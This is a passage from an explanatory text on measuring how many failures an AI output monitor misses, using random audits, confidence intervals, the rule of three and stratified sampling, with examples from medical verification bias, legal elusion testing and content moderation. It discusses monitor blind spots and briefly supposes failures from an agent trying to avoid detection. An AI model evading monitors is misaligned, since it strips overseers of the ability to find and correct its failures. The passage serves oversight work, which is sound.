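Ndichu and Ozawa tested a safeguard that accepted an update only if it neither lowered recall nor raised false positives on previously labelled alerts. On the hardest stream it rejected all 71 proposed updates, so the team would have used 3,550 labels and kept the original classifier. Testing on old labels can reveal that an update has broken something, but it can't show that the update catches a kind of failure missing from those labels.

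### When the labels point the wrong way

Selective labels can also teach a model something false. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The models were meant to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors can confirm it only with an invasive test, cardiac catheterization, so only patients who have the test get a definitive label.

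The researchers trained three models on patients who had been catheterized. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Among catheterized patients, the models scored between 0.74 and 0.77 at predicting who would need a procedure to restore blood flow. Among untested patients, they scored between 0.38 and 0.48 at predicting death or another major cardiac event within 30 days. This is worse than guessing, because the models tended to give higher scores to patients at lower risk.

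This happens because doctors use information the model doesn't have. They usually test a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else is alarming, such as severe symptoms or a blood test result. Tested patients with normal-looking ECGs are therefore disproportionately ill.

Suppose doctors test 90% of patients with abnormal ECGs. Among patients with normal-looking ECGs, they test 90% of those who have the disease and 5% of those who don't.

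| | Normal-looking ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 350 |
| Patients tested | 135 | 900 |
| Disease rate among tested patients | 90 / 135 = 67% | 315 / 900 = 35% |
| Disease rate among untested patients | 10 / 865 = 1% | 35 / 100 = 35% |

A model trained on the tested patients would learn that a normal-looking ECG means higher risk than an abnormal one, although the opposite is true among untested patients.

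Cardiac events are an imperfect substitute for a diagnosis, since untested patients can have them for other reasons. But the researchers also trained models on separate forms of the disease at a different hospital and applied them to the same untested patients. Models trained on forms of heart attack that tend to show up on an ECG scored between 0.68 and 0.71. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.31. The difference supports the researchers' explanation, because they evaluated all these models on the same patients with the same substitute outcome.

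In a simulation, weighting the tested patients by their chance of being tested given the ECG alone left the AUC unchanged at 0.38. Weights based on the true testing probabilities, which also depended on the doctors' other information, raised it to 0.64.

Retraining could mislead a monitor that reads only the text of an output if some outputs reach reviewers by other routes, such as user complaints. Reviewers would see bland-looking outputs mainly when someone had complained about them, and many of those would be real failures. The retrained monitor might then learn to treat blandness as a warning sign. If the team recorded why each output went to review, it could separate complaints from the monitor's own flags before retraining.

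### What exploration costs

Reviewers find far fewer failures by reading random unflagged outputs than by reading flagged ones. In the example with types A and B, 1,000 flagged outputs contain about 200 failures. If the model produces a million outputs a week, 1,000 random unflagged outputs contain an average of 0.4 failures, even after type B failures have risen to 400 a week. Reviewers whose managers judge them by failures found per hour would soon stop reading random outputs.

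But those rare finds can lead to a larger increase in recall. At a minute per output, reviewers would need about 42 hours on average to find the first type B failure. They could then search the log for similar outputs and label those as training data. If the next monitor caught 80% of type B, it would catch 320 more failures a week, and recall would rise from 16% to 80%. Reviewing outputs just below the threshold for the same 42 hours might reveal more type A failures at first. But the monitor misses only 20 of those a week, so catching all of them would raise recall to just 20%.

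If type B didn't exist, the team would probably find nothing new to train on in the 42 hours. Its confirmed failures would be the same in both cases, as in World A and World B. The random reads provide evidence about how much the monitor misses, even when they find no failures.

Some methods try to reduce the amount of exploration needed by targeting it. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* (2026) includes an algorithm that estimates how uncertain each prediction is and uses this to balance exploring against relying on what it has learned. A monitor using this approach would send unfamiliar outputs to reviewers more often. But if type B failures look like ordinary harmless outputs, the monitor's uncertainty about them will be low, so reviewers will need to sample low-scoring, routine-looking outputs to find them.

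## How does a random audit make missed failures measurable?

In a random audit, software picks unflagged outputs at random, giving each a known, non-zero chance of selection, and people review the ones picked. Every missed failure then has some chance of reaching a reviewer, so a team can estimate how many there are and how far off the estimate might be. In the running example, reading 5,000 unflagged outputs takes about 83 hours and is almost always enough to tell World A, where the monitor missed nothing, from World B, where it missed 1,800 failures.

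### The protocol

An audit has five steps:

1. List every unflagged output from a fixed period. For the week in the running example, the list has 999,000 entries.
2. Have software draw outputs from the list at random. Here it draws 5,000, and every output is equally likely to be chosen.
3. Record each output's review probability, which here is 5,000 / 999,000, or about 0.5%.
4. Give reviewers the same policy and instructions that they use for flagged outputs.
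5. Hide from reviewers whether the monitor flagged an output.

The list from which a random audit draws has to be complete, because an output missing from it can't be selected. Anthropic's July search for incidents missed a batch of transcripts because they weren't on its list, and a random draw from the same list would have missed them too.

The team also has to review the transcripts that were drawn. If reviewers swap a 40-page transcript for a shorter one, long transcripts have a lower chance of review than the one recorded, and the audit will undercount failures that occur mainly in long transcripts. Saving the random seed (the number the software uses to generate its choices) lets an outsider repeat the draw and check that nobody changed it.

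The last two steps matter because recall combines a count of failures among flagged outputs with a count among unflagged ones. If reviewers are stricter with one group, the two counts use different definitions of failure. A reviewer who knows that the monitor passed an output may expect it to be harmless. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, lists this bias among the reasons that checks of discarded documents can look too favourable. A simple remedy is to remove the monitor's scores and shuffle the 5,000 audited outputs together with the week's 1,000 flagged outputs, which reviewers have to read anyway.

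### Estimating missed failures and recall

In World B, an audit of 5,000 outputs finds nine failures on average. Take an audit that finds exactly nine. Each unflagged output had a 1-in-199.8 chance of review, so under inverse-probability weighting each of the nine counts as 199.8. In general, if reviewers find *r* failures among *n* outputs drawn with equal chances from N₀ unflagged outputs,

estimated missed failures = *r* × N₀ / *n*.

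Here that is 9 × 999,000 / 5,000, or about 1,800. If F is the number of confirmed failures among the flagged outputs,

estimated recall = F / (F + *r*N₀ / *n*),

which is 200 / (200 + 1,798), or 10%. The same nine failures give a miss rate among unflagged outputs of 9 / 5,000, or 0.18%, and a prevalence of about 0.2%.

Another draw of 5,000 might have turned up five failures or 14. The count very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. If audits found 4.12 failures on average, nine or more would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and if they found 17.08 on average, nine or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time. Those averages are the ends of the exact 95% interval, and multiplying them by 199.8 gives the corresponding range for missed failures.

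| | Low end | Estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures found per audit | 4.12 | 9 | 17.08 |
| Missed failures | About 820 | About 1,800 | About 3,410 |
| Recall | 19.6% | 10.0% | 5.5% |

Intervals calculated this way include the true number in at least 95% of audits. This interval is wide, but the team can now be fairly confident that its monitor misses at least four in five failures. The flag-only records were consistent with any recall from 0.02% to 100%. The same audit would always find nothing in World A, but it would find nothing less than once in 8,000 audits in World B.

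### Why the draw is enough

This arithmetic holds however the failures arise and however the monitor works. The 1,800 failures could all be in one language, from one afternoon or from an agent trying to avoid detection. They are already in the log when the software draws the sample at random, and each has the same 1-in-199.8 chance of being selected. Statisticians call this *design-based* inference because its validity comes from how the sample is drawn, not from a model of the data.

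A *convenience sample* consists of whatever is easiest to review, such as the first 5,000 unflagged outputs on Monday morning. Suppose 20,000 of the week's unflagged outputs are in Swahili, these include all 1,800 missed failures, and most Swahili traffic arrives in the evening. A random sample of 5,000 from the whole week would contain about 100 Swahili outputs and, on average, nine failures. The Monday-morning sample might contain no Swahili, and reading twice as many outputs from that morning wouldn't help.

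The team could assume that Monday-morning outputs fail as often as the rest, but that would be another untested assumption about outputs nobody has read. Any failures the team found would raise the known minimum number of failures, as user complaints do, but the team couldn't use them to estimate the total.

Random sampling needs minimal assumptions but produces wide confidence intervals, as Webber (2012) acknowledges in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*. Stronger assumptions narrow the intervals, but it is then uncertain whether those assumptions hold. Webber writes that extending a curve observed for the top hundred search results to the first million "requires some courage".

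### The Begg-Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes, who analyzed verification bias in 1983, also proposed a correction for it. Among people with a negative test, some usually get the definitive examination anyway. The correction takes the disease rate among these *verified negatives* and applies it to everyone else who tested negative. It does the same for people with a positive test. This is how Cronin and Vickers scaled up the biopsy results in their hypothetical screening programme, where the corrected sensitivity is

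(50/75 × 100) / (50/75 × 100 + 5/40 × 400) = 66.7 / 116.7 = 57%.

The audit estimates recall with the same formula. Reviewers read every flagged output, so the 200 confirmed failures need no scaling. The 5,000 audited outputs correspond to the 40 patients biopsied after a normal scan. Under flag-only review, no one checks the unflagged outputs, so there is no failure rate to apply to them.

In medicine, though, verified negatives are rarely a random sample. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, explain that the correction assumes verified negatives have the same disease rate as all negatives. They recommend verifying a random selection of negatives. Their data come from a trial that gave 403 men three screening tests for prostate cancer and advised a biopsy if any test was positive. All three tests were negative for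 221 men. Only one of them had a biopsy, because software reading his scan spotted a lesion. The correction in effect assumes that the other 220 share his diagnosis.

A breast cancer study, *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret, 2022), shows how large this error can be. It evaluated a test that examines cells drawn from a tumour through a needle. The test was negative for 771 tumours. Pathologists examined tissue from 139 of them and found 24 cancers, a rate of 17%. Applied to the other 632, that rate implies 109 more missed cancers. The corrected sensitivity is 86%, compared with 97% when the researchers also counted diagnoses from follow-up scans.

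But doctors had followed up 472 of those 632 tumours with scans and recorded only one cancer. At a rate of 17%, about 80 would have been cancerous. Scans are less accurate than tissue examination, but they are unlikely to have missed nearly all of these cancers. More likely, doctors sent tissue for examination mainly when a scan or physical examination already looked worrying, so the 139 were at unusually high risk. A team that applied the failure rate from user complaints to all its unflagged outputs would make the same mistake. Using a random sample of the negative tumours for the correction would have avoided this bias.

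### When reviewers find only a few missed cases

Even when its assumption holds, the correction becomes unstable if the verified negatives include few people with the disease. In the screening example, Cronin and Vickers varied the number of cancers among the 40 patients with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity was 57% with five cancers, 77% with two, 87% with one and 100% with none. One patient's diagnosis could therefore move the result by ten points or more in a study of 500 people.

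They then ran a simulation with 5,000 people, 10% of whom had a disease. The test's true AUC, the same measure of ranking as in the ECG study, was 0.750. They hid most of the diagnoses and used the correction to estimate the AUC from the rest. In the main version, 10% of people kept their diagnoses. The chance of keeping one rose from 0.6% for the lowest-scoring tenth to 34% for the highest-scoring tenth. This chance depended only on the score, so the correction's assumption held.

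The researchers first did this five times with the same 5,000 people. The lower-scoring half included 99 people with the disease, but each time only zero to four of them kept their diagnoses. The corrected AUC ranged from 0.550, barely better than guessing, to 0.852. The researchers then repeated the whole simulation 2,000 times under several patterns of verification.

| Share of people verified | Who was verified | Middle 95% of AUC estimates | 95% intervals that contained the true AUC |
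|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Everyone | 0.728 to 0.774 | 95% |
| 10% | Mostly people with high scores | 0.577 to 0.860 | 77% |
| 60% | More people with high scores, but some at every level | 0.713 to 0.786 | 93% |
| 10% | People at all levels, fairly evenly | 0.677 to 0.820 | 93% |
| 60% | Almost nobody in the lowest 40% of scores | 0.552 to 0.819 | 67% |

The last two rows matter most for AI oversight. About 500 diagnoses spread across all scores produced more reliable estimates than about 3,000 concentrated among high scores. Extra review time does the least to improve a team's estimate of recall when it goes to outputs near the top of the monitor's ranking.

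With 10% verified, the average estimate was 0.758, so the correction had little bias. But individual estimates varied widely, and their intervals were too narrow. Cronin and Vickers built the intervals by *bootstrapping*, which repeatedly resamples the observed data. If the data contain no missed cases, none of the resamples will either.

They found the same fragility in published research. A study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, based on definitive examinations of 122 of its 435 participants. None of the examined participants who had tested negative had the disease, and a single case among them would have lowered the figure to 70%. A larger study of a heart scan found 32 missed cases and reported a sensitivity of 65%. Changing the 32 to 25 or 40 would have moved the sensitivity only to 68% or 62%.

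The simulation measured AUC, not recall at a single threshold, and the disease it modeled was far more common than failures are in the running example. A random sample of 500 people would include about 50 with the disease, whereas 500 unflagged outputs from World B would contain about one failure. An AI audit therefore needs many more labels to find the same number of missed cases. If the audit finds nine missed failures, the estimated recall is 10%. Finding one more would lower the estimate to 9.1%, and finding one fewer would raise it to 11.1%.

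### Choosing an interval for recall

Webber studied the same estimation problem in document searches, where recall is the share of relevant documents that a search retrieves. He showed that the usual estimate of recall tends to be too high when the sample contains few missed documents. In his example, a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 others among the 100,000 documents it doesn't retrieve, so its true recall is 25%. If researchers repeatedly sample 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents, their recall estimates average 31%.

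The recall estimate is biased upward because undercounting misses raises it more than overcounting them by the same amount lowers it. The sample of unretrieved documents should contain three relevant ones. If the estimate for the retrieved group is correct, finding three gives the right recall of 25%. Finding two fewer gives 50%, and finding two more gives 17%.

In World B, recall estimates from many audits of 5,000 outputs would average about 11.1%, while the true recall is 10%. The estimated number of missed failures is unbiased. A team that audits every week should therefore add up its estimated misses over several weeks and calculate recall from the total, instead of averaging the weekly recall figures.

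Webber also compared nine ways of calculating a 95% interval for recall. He simulated 1,000 searches in each of three settings and drew 1,000 samples from each search. The table shows how often the intervals from five of the methods contained the true recall.

| Method | Wide range of searches | Large legal collections | Small collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating recall as a simple proportion | 90% | 70% | 93% |
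| Normal approximation | 94% | 86% | 93% |
| Normal approximation, with two added to each count | 95% | 83% | 93% |
| Koopman's method for the ratio of two proportions | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| Beta-binomial | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The legal setting most closely resembles an AI audit. Relevant documents were scarce, and the samples typically covered about 0.5% of the unretrieved documents, the same share as in the World B audit.

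The normal approximation adds and subtracts the same margin from the estimate, although the possible errors are lopsided. If the sample of unretrieved documents contains nothing relevant, the approximation gives a recall of 100% with no margin of error. In a 2009 public evaluation of legal search systems, it gave an upper limit of 107% for one team's recall, even though the team had missed several documents known to be relevant.

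Webber recommends the beta-binomial method. It starts from a weak assumption about how many relevant documents each group contains and updates it with the sample. It then simulates thousands of pairs of totals that fit the results, calculates recall for each pair and reports the middle 95%. For the World B audit, this gives a recall interval of about 6% to 18%, compared with about 4% to 16% for the normal approximation. The exact Poisson interval of 5.5% to 19.6% is slightly wider than Webber's because it guarantees at least 95% coverage, while his method is designed to give 95% on average.

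Reporting an interval also removes an incentive to keep the audit small. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search and report a single figure benefit from a small sample, because it is less likely to contain anything they missed. In World B, an audit of only 100 unflagged outputs would find no failures about 83% of the time, and the team could then report an estimated recall of 100%.

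### Sampling discarded documents in lawsuits

American courts have been arguing about audits like this for years. In a civil lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other's requests. Large companies have millions of documents, so they use keyword searches or *technology-assisted review*, in which software predicts which documents are relevant and lawyers read the ones it ranks as most likely to be. The other side sees only the documents the company hands over.

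Lawyers call the discarded documents the *null set*. The law firm Sidley defines *elusion testing* as reviewing a random sample of them. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a federal case in Illinois, the plaintiffs wanted this test. The defendants opposed it and offered to discuss further searches if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that certain categories of documents were missing.

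The defendants' proposal would have worked only for gaps that the plaintiffs could recognise from outside. Similarly, checking a monitor against employees' reports tests it only on failures that employees notice. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* (2018), Judge Iain Johnston made elusion testing part of the search procedure.

A more thorough protocol came from an antitrust case about chicken producers. Gilbert (2018), in *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*, requires random samples from three groups:

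- 500 documents that the review identified as relevant
- 500 that a human reviewer rejected
- 2,000 that the software excluded from human review

A lawyer who knows the subject reads all 3,000 documents as a single set, without knowing which group each came from or how anyone had previously labelled it. The company scales each group's results up to the size of the group and calculates recall. The order treats a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but the parties must also consider whether the missed documents are important or merely repeat what they already have. If many important ones remain, the review continues and the company repeats the test as needed.

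The other two samples test something that a sample of unread documents can't. ACEDS gives a hypothetical example with 5,000,000 documents.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers judged relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers judged irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

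A company that sampled only the unread documents would assume that the 250,000 documents reviewers marked relevant were all relevant, and would estimate recall at 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Using all three samples gives 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%, mostly because reviewers had read and wrongly rejected 300,000 relevant documents.

Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, has advised plaintiffs in several large cases, and he chose numbers that make the contrast stark. But he also cites large gaps in real reviews. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) studied reviews for a lawsuit in Ireland. Forrest lists five of its comparisons in which sampling only unread documents gave a recall 16 to 36 percentage points higher than sampling all the groups, including one of 91% against 55%. In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave reported a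 recall of 100% from a sample of unread documents and 64% from a blind review of a random sample of the whole collection.

The World B audit is an elusion test in this sense because it samples only unflagged outputs and relies on the reviewers' verdicts for the flagged ones. For the fuller protocol, a team can also have an expert blindly re-read a sample of the flagged outputs that reviewers confirmed and a sample of those they dismissed. This would help reveal reviewer error.

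Some courts now require the fuller version. In a 2025 dispute over insulin prices, the pharmacy benefit company Express Scripts wanted to exclude documents that had been through quality control from its test. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025) reports that Judge Singh feared "opaque and potentially unreliable" results and ordered the company to follow the procedure from the chicken case. But the question isn't settled everywhere, and in July 2026 the parties in a case involving Zelis, a healthcare payments company, told the court in a *Joint Status Report* (2026) that they had submitted competing protocols and disagreed about how to validate the review.

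The chicken order calls for a single estimate of recall, without an interval. If 2,000 documents are sampled from 4,000,000 unread ones, each relevant document in the sample represents 2,000 relevant documents in the unread set. Finding two would give an estimate of 4,000 missed documents, but the exact 95% interval would run from about 500 to about 14,400.

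## How large must the audit be, and where should it look?

An audit of 5,000 unflagged outputs can show that a monitor with 10% recall is bad, but showing that a monitor is good takes many more reviews. If reviewers find no failures among the 5,000, the team can be confident only that recall is at least 25%. To claim at least 90%, the team would have to review about 135,000 unflagged outputs and find no failures. A team can often get a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews by sampling high-scoring outputs more heavily, as long as every output has some chance of being reviewed.

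### When reviewers find nothing

Suppose a share *p* of the unflagged outputs are failures. The chance that one randomly drawn output is harmless is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* outputs in an audit are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean audit (one that finds no failures), set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

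*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

This is the *rule of three*. If the failure rate were above 3 / *n*, fewer than one audit in 20 would find no failures. With 5,000 reviews, the limit is 0.06%, or about 600 of the 999,000 unflagged outputs. The monitor's recall is then at least 200 / 800, or 25%. Even in World A, where the monitor misses nothing, a team that reviewed 5,000 outputs could claim only that recall is at least 25%.

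The 600 is an upper limit, not an estimate. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance prefers this limit to the rate of side effects reported after the drug goes on sale, even though the limit can make a side effect look more common than it is. A team choosing between a clean audit and a count of user complaints should likewise use the audit, because complaints give no upper limit.

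The 3 comes from accepting a 5% risk of error. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a general formula for other levels of risk. At 1%, the 3 becomes 4.6, which raises the limit to about 920 missed failures and lowers the recall floor to 18%.

The rule also works within subgroups, but smaller samples give higher limits. The audit would include only about 100 of the week's 20,000 Swahili outputs. If all 100 are harmless, the limit for Swahili is 3%, or up to 600 failures, which is 50 times the overall limit in percentage terms. A team particularly worried about Swahili has to sample more of it.

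### Claiming high recall

With F confirmed failures and N₀ unflagged outputs, as before, the monitor can have missed at most F(1 − R) / R failures if its recall is at least R. By the rule of three, ruling out more than that takes

*n* = 3 × N₀ × R / (F × (1 − R))

clean reviews. For 90% recall the monitor can have missed at most 22 failures, and *n* is about 135,000.

That figure is slightly too high, because the rule of three ignores the fact that reviewers never read the same output twice. Once they have read a large share of the list, fewer places remain where a failure could be. If the list contains M missed failures, the chance that an audit of *n* outputs includes none of them is about

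(1 − *n* / N₀)ᴹ.

This formula reduces the 135,000 to about 122,000. Statisticians call this kind of adjustment a *finite-population correction*. For a simple random sample, the correction multiplies the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) by √(1 − *n* / N₀). With 5,000 reviews from 999,000 outputs, this reduces the standard error by only a quarter of one percent.

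| Recall to show | Most missed failures allowed | Clean reviews, rule of three | Clean reviews, corrected | Hours at a minute each, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 600 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 83 |
| 50% | 200 | 15,000 | 14,800 | 250 |
| 80% | 50 | 60,000 | 57,000 | 950 |
| 90% | 22 | 135,000 | 122,000 | 2,030 |
| 95% | 10 | 285,000 | 238,000 | 3,970 |

The correction matters most when reviewers read nearly everything. *Missing data as data* notes that reports of no burglaries from 99% of a city's residents are much better evidence of a burglary-free city than the same reports from only 10%. If reviewers had read 99% of the unflagged outputs and found no failures, they would have had only a 1% chance of missing a single failure, but the uncorrected rule would still allow for three.

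An audit may find missed failures even when the monitor is very good. A monitor that misses five failures a week has a recall of 97.6%, but an audit of 122,000 outputs would include at least one of those five about half the time. If the audit found one, the team would need a multiplier of 4.7 instead of 3, so the uncorrected audit size for a claim of 90% recall would rise from 135,000 to about 213,000.

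The team can spread the work over several months. Suppose it reads 5,000 unflagged outputs a week for 27 weeks and finds no failures, while reviewers confirm 200 flagged failures a week. The limit is still about 600 missed failures, but it now covers the whole period, and reviewers have confirmed 5,400 failures in that time. Recall is therefore at least 5,400 / 6,000, or 90%. The reading still takes 2,250 hours in total, but the result is an average over the 27 weeks. All 600 missed failures could have occurred in the last week, after users discovered a new kind of misuse.

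### Estimating the number of misses precisely

When an audit finds failures, its precision depends mainly on how many it finds. With *r* failures in a simple random sample, the standard error is about 1/√*r* times the estimate. The nine failures from World B give an estimate of 1,800 with a standard error of about 600. Finding 100 failures would reduce the standard error to about a tenth of the estimate.

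*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) calculates how many labels it takes to estimate a failure rate to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence. A rate of 1% takes about 9,500 labels, and a rate of 0.1% takes about 96,000. Halving the margin to 10% quadruples both numbers. By the same formula, estimating World B's rate of 0.18% to within 20% would take about 53,000 reviews, or nearly 900 hours.

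Few decisions need that much precision. After 5,000 reviews, the team in World B already knows that its monitor misses at least four in five failures, and it would presumably start fixing the monitor whether recall was 8% or 12%.

### Sampling some outputs more heavily

A simple random sample of World B spends most of its reviews on outputs that the monitor scored as very unlikely to be failures. In *stratified sampling*, the team divides the outputs into groups, called strata, and samples each at its own rate. If stratum *h* contains N*ₕ* outputs, and reviewers read *nₕ* of them and find *rₕ* failures, the estimated number of misses is the sum of N*ₕrₕ* / *nₕ* over all the strata. Leaving out the finite-population correction, its standard error is the square root of the sum of

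N*ₕ*² × *pₕ*(1 − *pₕ*) / *nₕ*,

where *pₕ* is the stratum's true failure rate.

Suppose the scores in World B are informative below the threshold. The 49,000 highest-scoring unflagged outputs contain 1,470 of the missed failures, a rate of 3%, and the other 950,000 contain 330, a rate of about 0.035%. If the team split its 5,000 reviews equally between the two groups, each failure found in the high-score group would count as 19.6, and each one in the low-score group as 380. The standard error would fall from 599 to 392.

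The best split follows a rule called *Neyman allocation*, which makes the number of reviews in each stratum proportional to

N*ₕ* × √(*pₕ*(1 − *pₕ*)).

The second factor measures how much the verdicts vary within the stratum. It is 0.171 for the high-score group and 0.0186 for the low-score group, and multiplying by the group sizes gives about 8,360 and 17,700. The high-score group therefore gets 32% of the reviews, or 1,604. The low-score group gets the other 3,396 despite its very low failure rate, because it is 19 times as large. With this allocation, the standard error is 369, and a simple random sample would need about 13,200 reviews to match it.

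These gains depend on the scores being informative. Suppose instead that all 1,800 missed failures are in the low-score group, because the monitor can't detect them at all.

| Design | High-score outputs read | Low-score outputs read | Standard error, 1,470 misses in high-score group | Standard error, all 1,800 in low-score group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 245 | About 4,755 | 599 | 599 |
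| Equal split | 2,500 | 2,500 | 392 | 826 |
| Neyman split for the first case | 1,604 | 3,396 | 369 | 709 |
| High-score group only | 5,000 | 0 | 118, around an average estimate of 1,470 | 0, around an estimate of 0 |

Both stratified designs do worse than simple sampling in the last column, but their estimates are still unbiased, and the team can see from the larger standard error how far off they could be. The design in the bottom row has the smallest standard error in both columns, but its estimates are wrong. When the monitor recognises none of the failures it misses, this design gives an estimate of zero missed failures, with no apparent uncertainty.

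So a team can use scores to raise or lower a stratum's sampling rate, but no stratum's rate can be zero.

### Setting the rates without knowing where the failures are

Neyman allocation requires the failure rate in each stratum, which is what the team is trying to find out. Wei and colleagues first label a small *pilot* sample from every stratum, then use the results to set the sampling rates for the remaining labels.

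The paper's method was developed for the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The paper argues that regulators should take this to mean precision and recall. In its example, a simple keyword filter classified nearly 95% of comments in a public dataset correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

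A pilot could easily lead a team to stop reviewing a stratum. Suppose reviewers read 250 outputs from each of the two groups in World B and find eight failures in the high-score group. They have a 92% chance of finding none in the low-score group. If they find none, that group's estimated failure rate will be zero, and Neyman allocation will give it no further reviews. Wei and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary harmless output to each stratum's pilot results. The low-score group would then get about 87% of the reviews. That is more than the ideal 68%, but reviewing this group too much is safer than reviewing it too little.

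In their simulation, the best combination of strata and pilot size saved up to half the labels that simple random sampling needed, while the worst saved nothing. Using too many strata wasted labels because each stratum needed its own pilot. They then labelled comments from six Reddit communities, with 50 comments from each of eight score bands, and calculated that stratifying would reduce the labels needed by 15% to 42%. The classifier that supplied the scores was trained on a different Reddit community, so the scores don't have to be especially good to help.

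An equal split isn't always better than a simple random sample, even when scores are informative. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, estimated a language model's accuracy on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, using its stated confidence to form the strata. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every stratum got the same number of labels, 2.46 when each got labels in proportion to its size, and 2.41 under Neyman allocation. The model was wrong about a fifth of the time, and a few levels of confidence covered most of its answers, so an equal split wasted labels on nearly empty strata. In World B, by contrast, allocating reviews in proportion to size would give a standard error of 592, hardly better than simple sampling, because most of the missed failures are in a small group.

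### Sampling in proportion to a score

A team can also give every output its own sampling rate. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, does this each day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. It draws each item with a probability proportional to

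*views* × (*score*^γ + ε).

The score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponent γ controls how strongly the sampling favours high scores, and ε is a small positive floor that ensures items with very low scores can still be sampled. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. Inverse-probability weighting then corrects for the uneven sampling. The scores are not used to decide what counts as a violation.

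Over a year of daily use, samples drawn with γ = 1 contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. In a simulation with made-up data, moving from γ = 0 to γ = 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, which would otherwise take more than three times as many labels. But γ = 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as γ = 1. With that exponent, an item that scores 0.2 is 256 times less likely to be drawn than an equally viewed item that scores 0.8. When a low-scoring item in the sample is a violation, it gets so much weight that it dominates the estimate.

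Dobi and colleagues also tested the effect of worse scores. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the intervals widened by 27% with moderately degraded scores and by 63% with badly degraded ones.

This method might work less well in AI oversight than in the simulation. The simulated violations scored 0.8 on average and the harmless items 0.2, so very few violations scored near zero and the floor of one in a million hardly mattered. It would matter for failures that a monitor can't recognise. They would have some chance of review, but with a floor that low, reviewers would almost never see one.

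Reserving part of the audit for a simple random sample sets a more useful floor. If half of the 5,000 reviews are drawn uniformly at random and scores guide the other half, every output is at least half as likely to be read as it would be in a fully uniform audit. The standard error in World B then can't exceed about 599 × √2, or 847, wherever the failures are.

An audit can also combine strata with scores. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide cases into strata, give each stratum labels in proportion to its size, and then favour high-scoring cases within each stratum. They don't use Neyman allocation because they think estimating the variation in each stratum would take too many labels. Every case must have a non-zero chance of selection.

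The two Amazon researchers tested the design on six datasets. The one most like an audit was a proprietary set of 342,035 cases, of which the model got 0.44% wrong. They measured efficiency by dividing the average squared error of a simple random sample by that of each design.

| Design | 500 labels | 2,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Strata only | 2.57 | 2.43 |
| Scores only | 4.18 | 4.86 |
| Strata and scores | 6.32 | 4.53 |

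An efficiency of 6.32 means that 500 labels were as informative as about 3,160 random ones. With 2,500 labels, the combined design was slightly less efficient than sampling by score alone, but the difference was well within the margin of error. On a small set of handwritten digits, it was clearly less efficient, at 2.20 against 3.44. Its main advantage is that it protects against bad scores. On a breast cancer dataset, sampling by score alone did worse than random sampling, with an efficiency of 0.92, while the combined design reached 1.65.

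### Intervals when failures have different weights

Unequal sampling rates make it harder to calculate a reliable confidence interval. With the equal split in World B, 2,500 reviews of the low-score group find 0.87 failures on average, and about 42% of such audits find none in that group. If reviewers find 75 failures in the high-score group and none in the low-score group, the estimate is 1,470 failures. The normal approximation gives a 95% interval of about 1,140 to 1,800, but by the rule of three, the low-score group alone could contain 1,140 more failures.

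Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, faced this problem when estimating how often its cars do something undesirable. *Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023) describes how algorithms searched driving logs for possible events and people reviewed a stratified random sample of them. Reviewers worked in tiers. The less expert ones discarded obvious false alarms and passed on the rest. If reviewers read a tenth of the candidates in the first tier and half of those passed to the second, each event confirmed in the second tier counts as 20 in the estimate.

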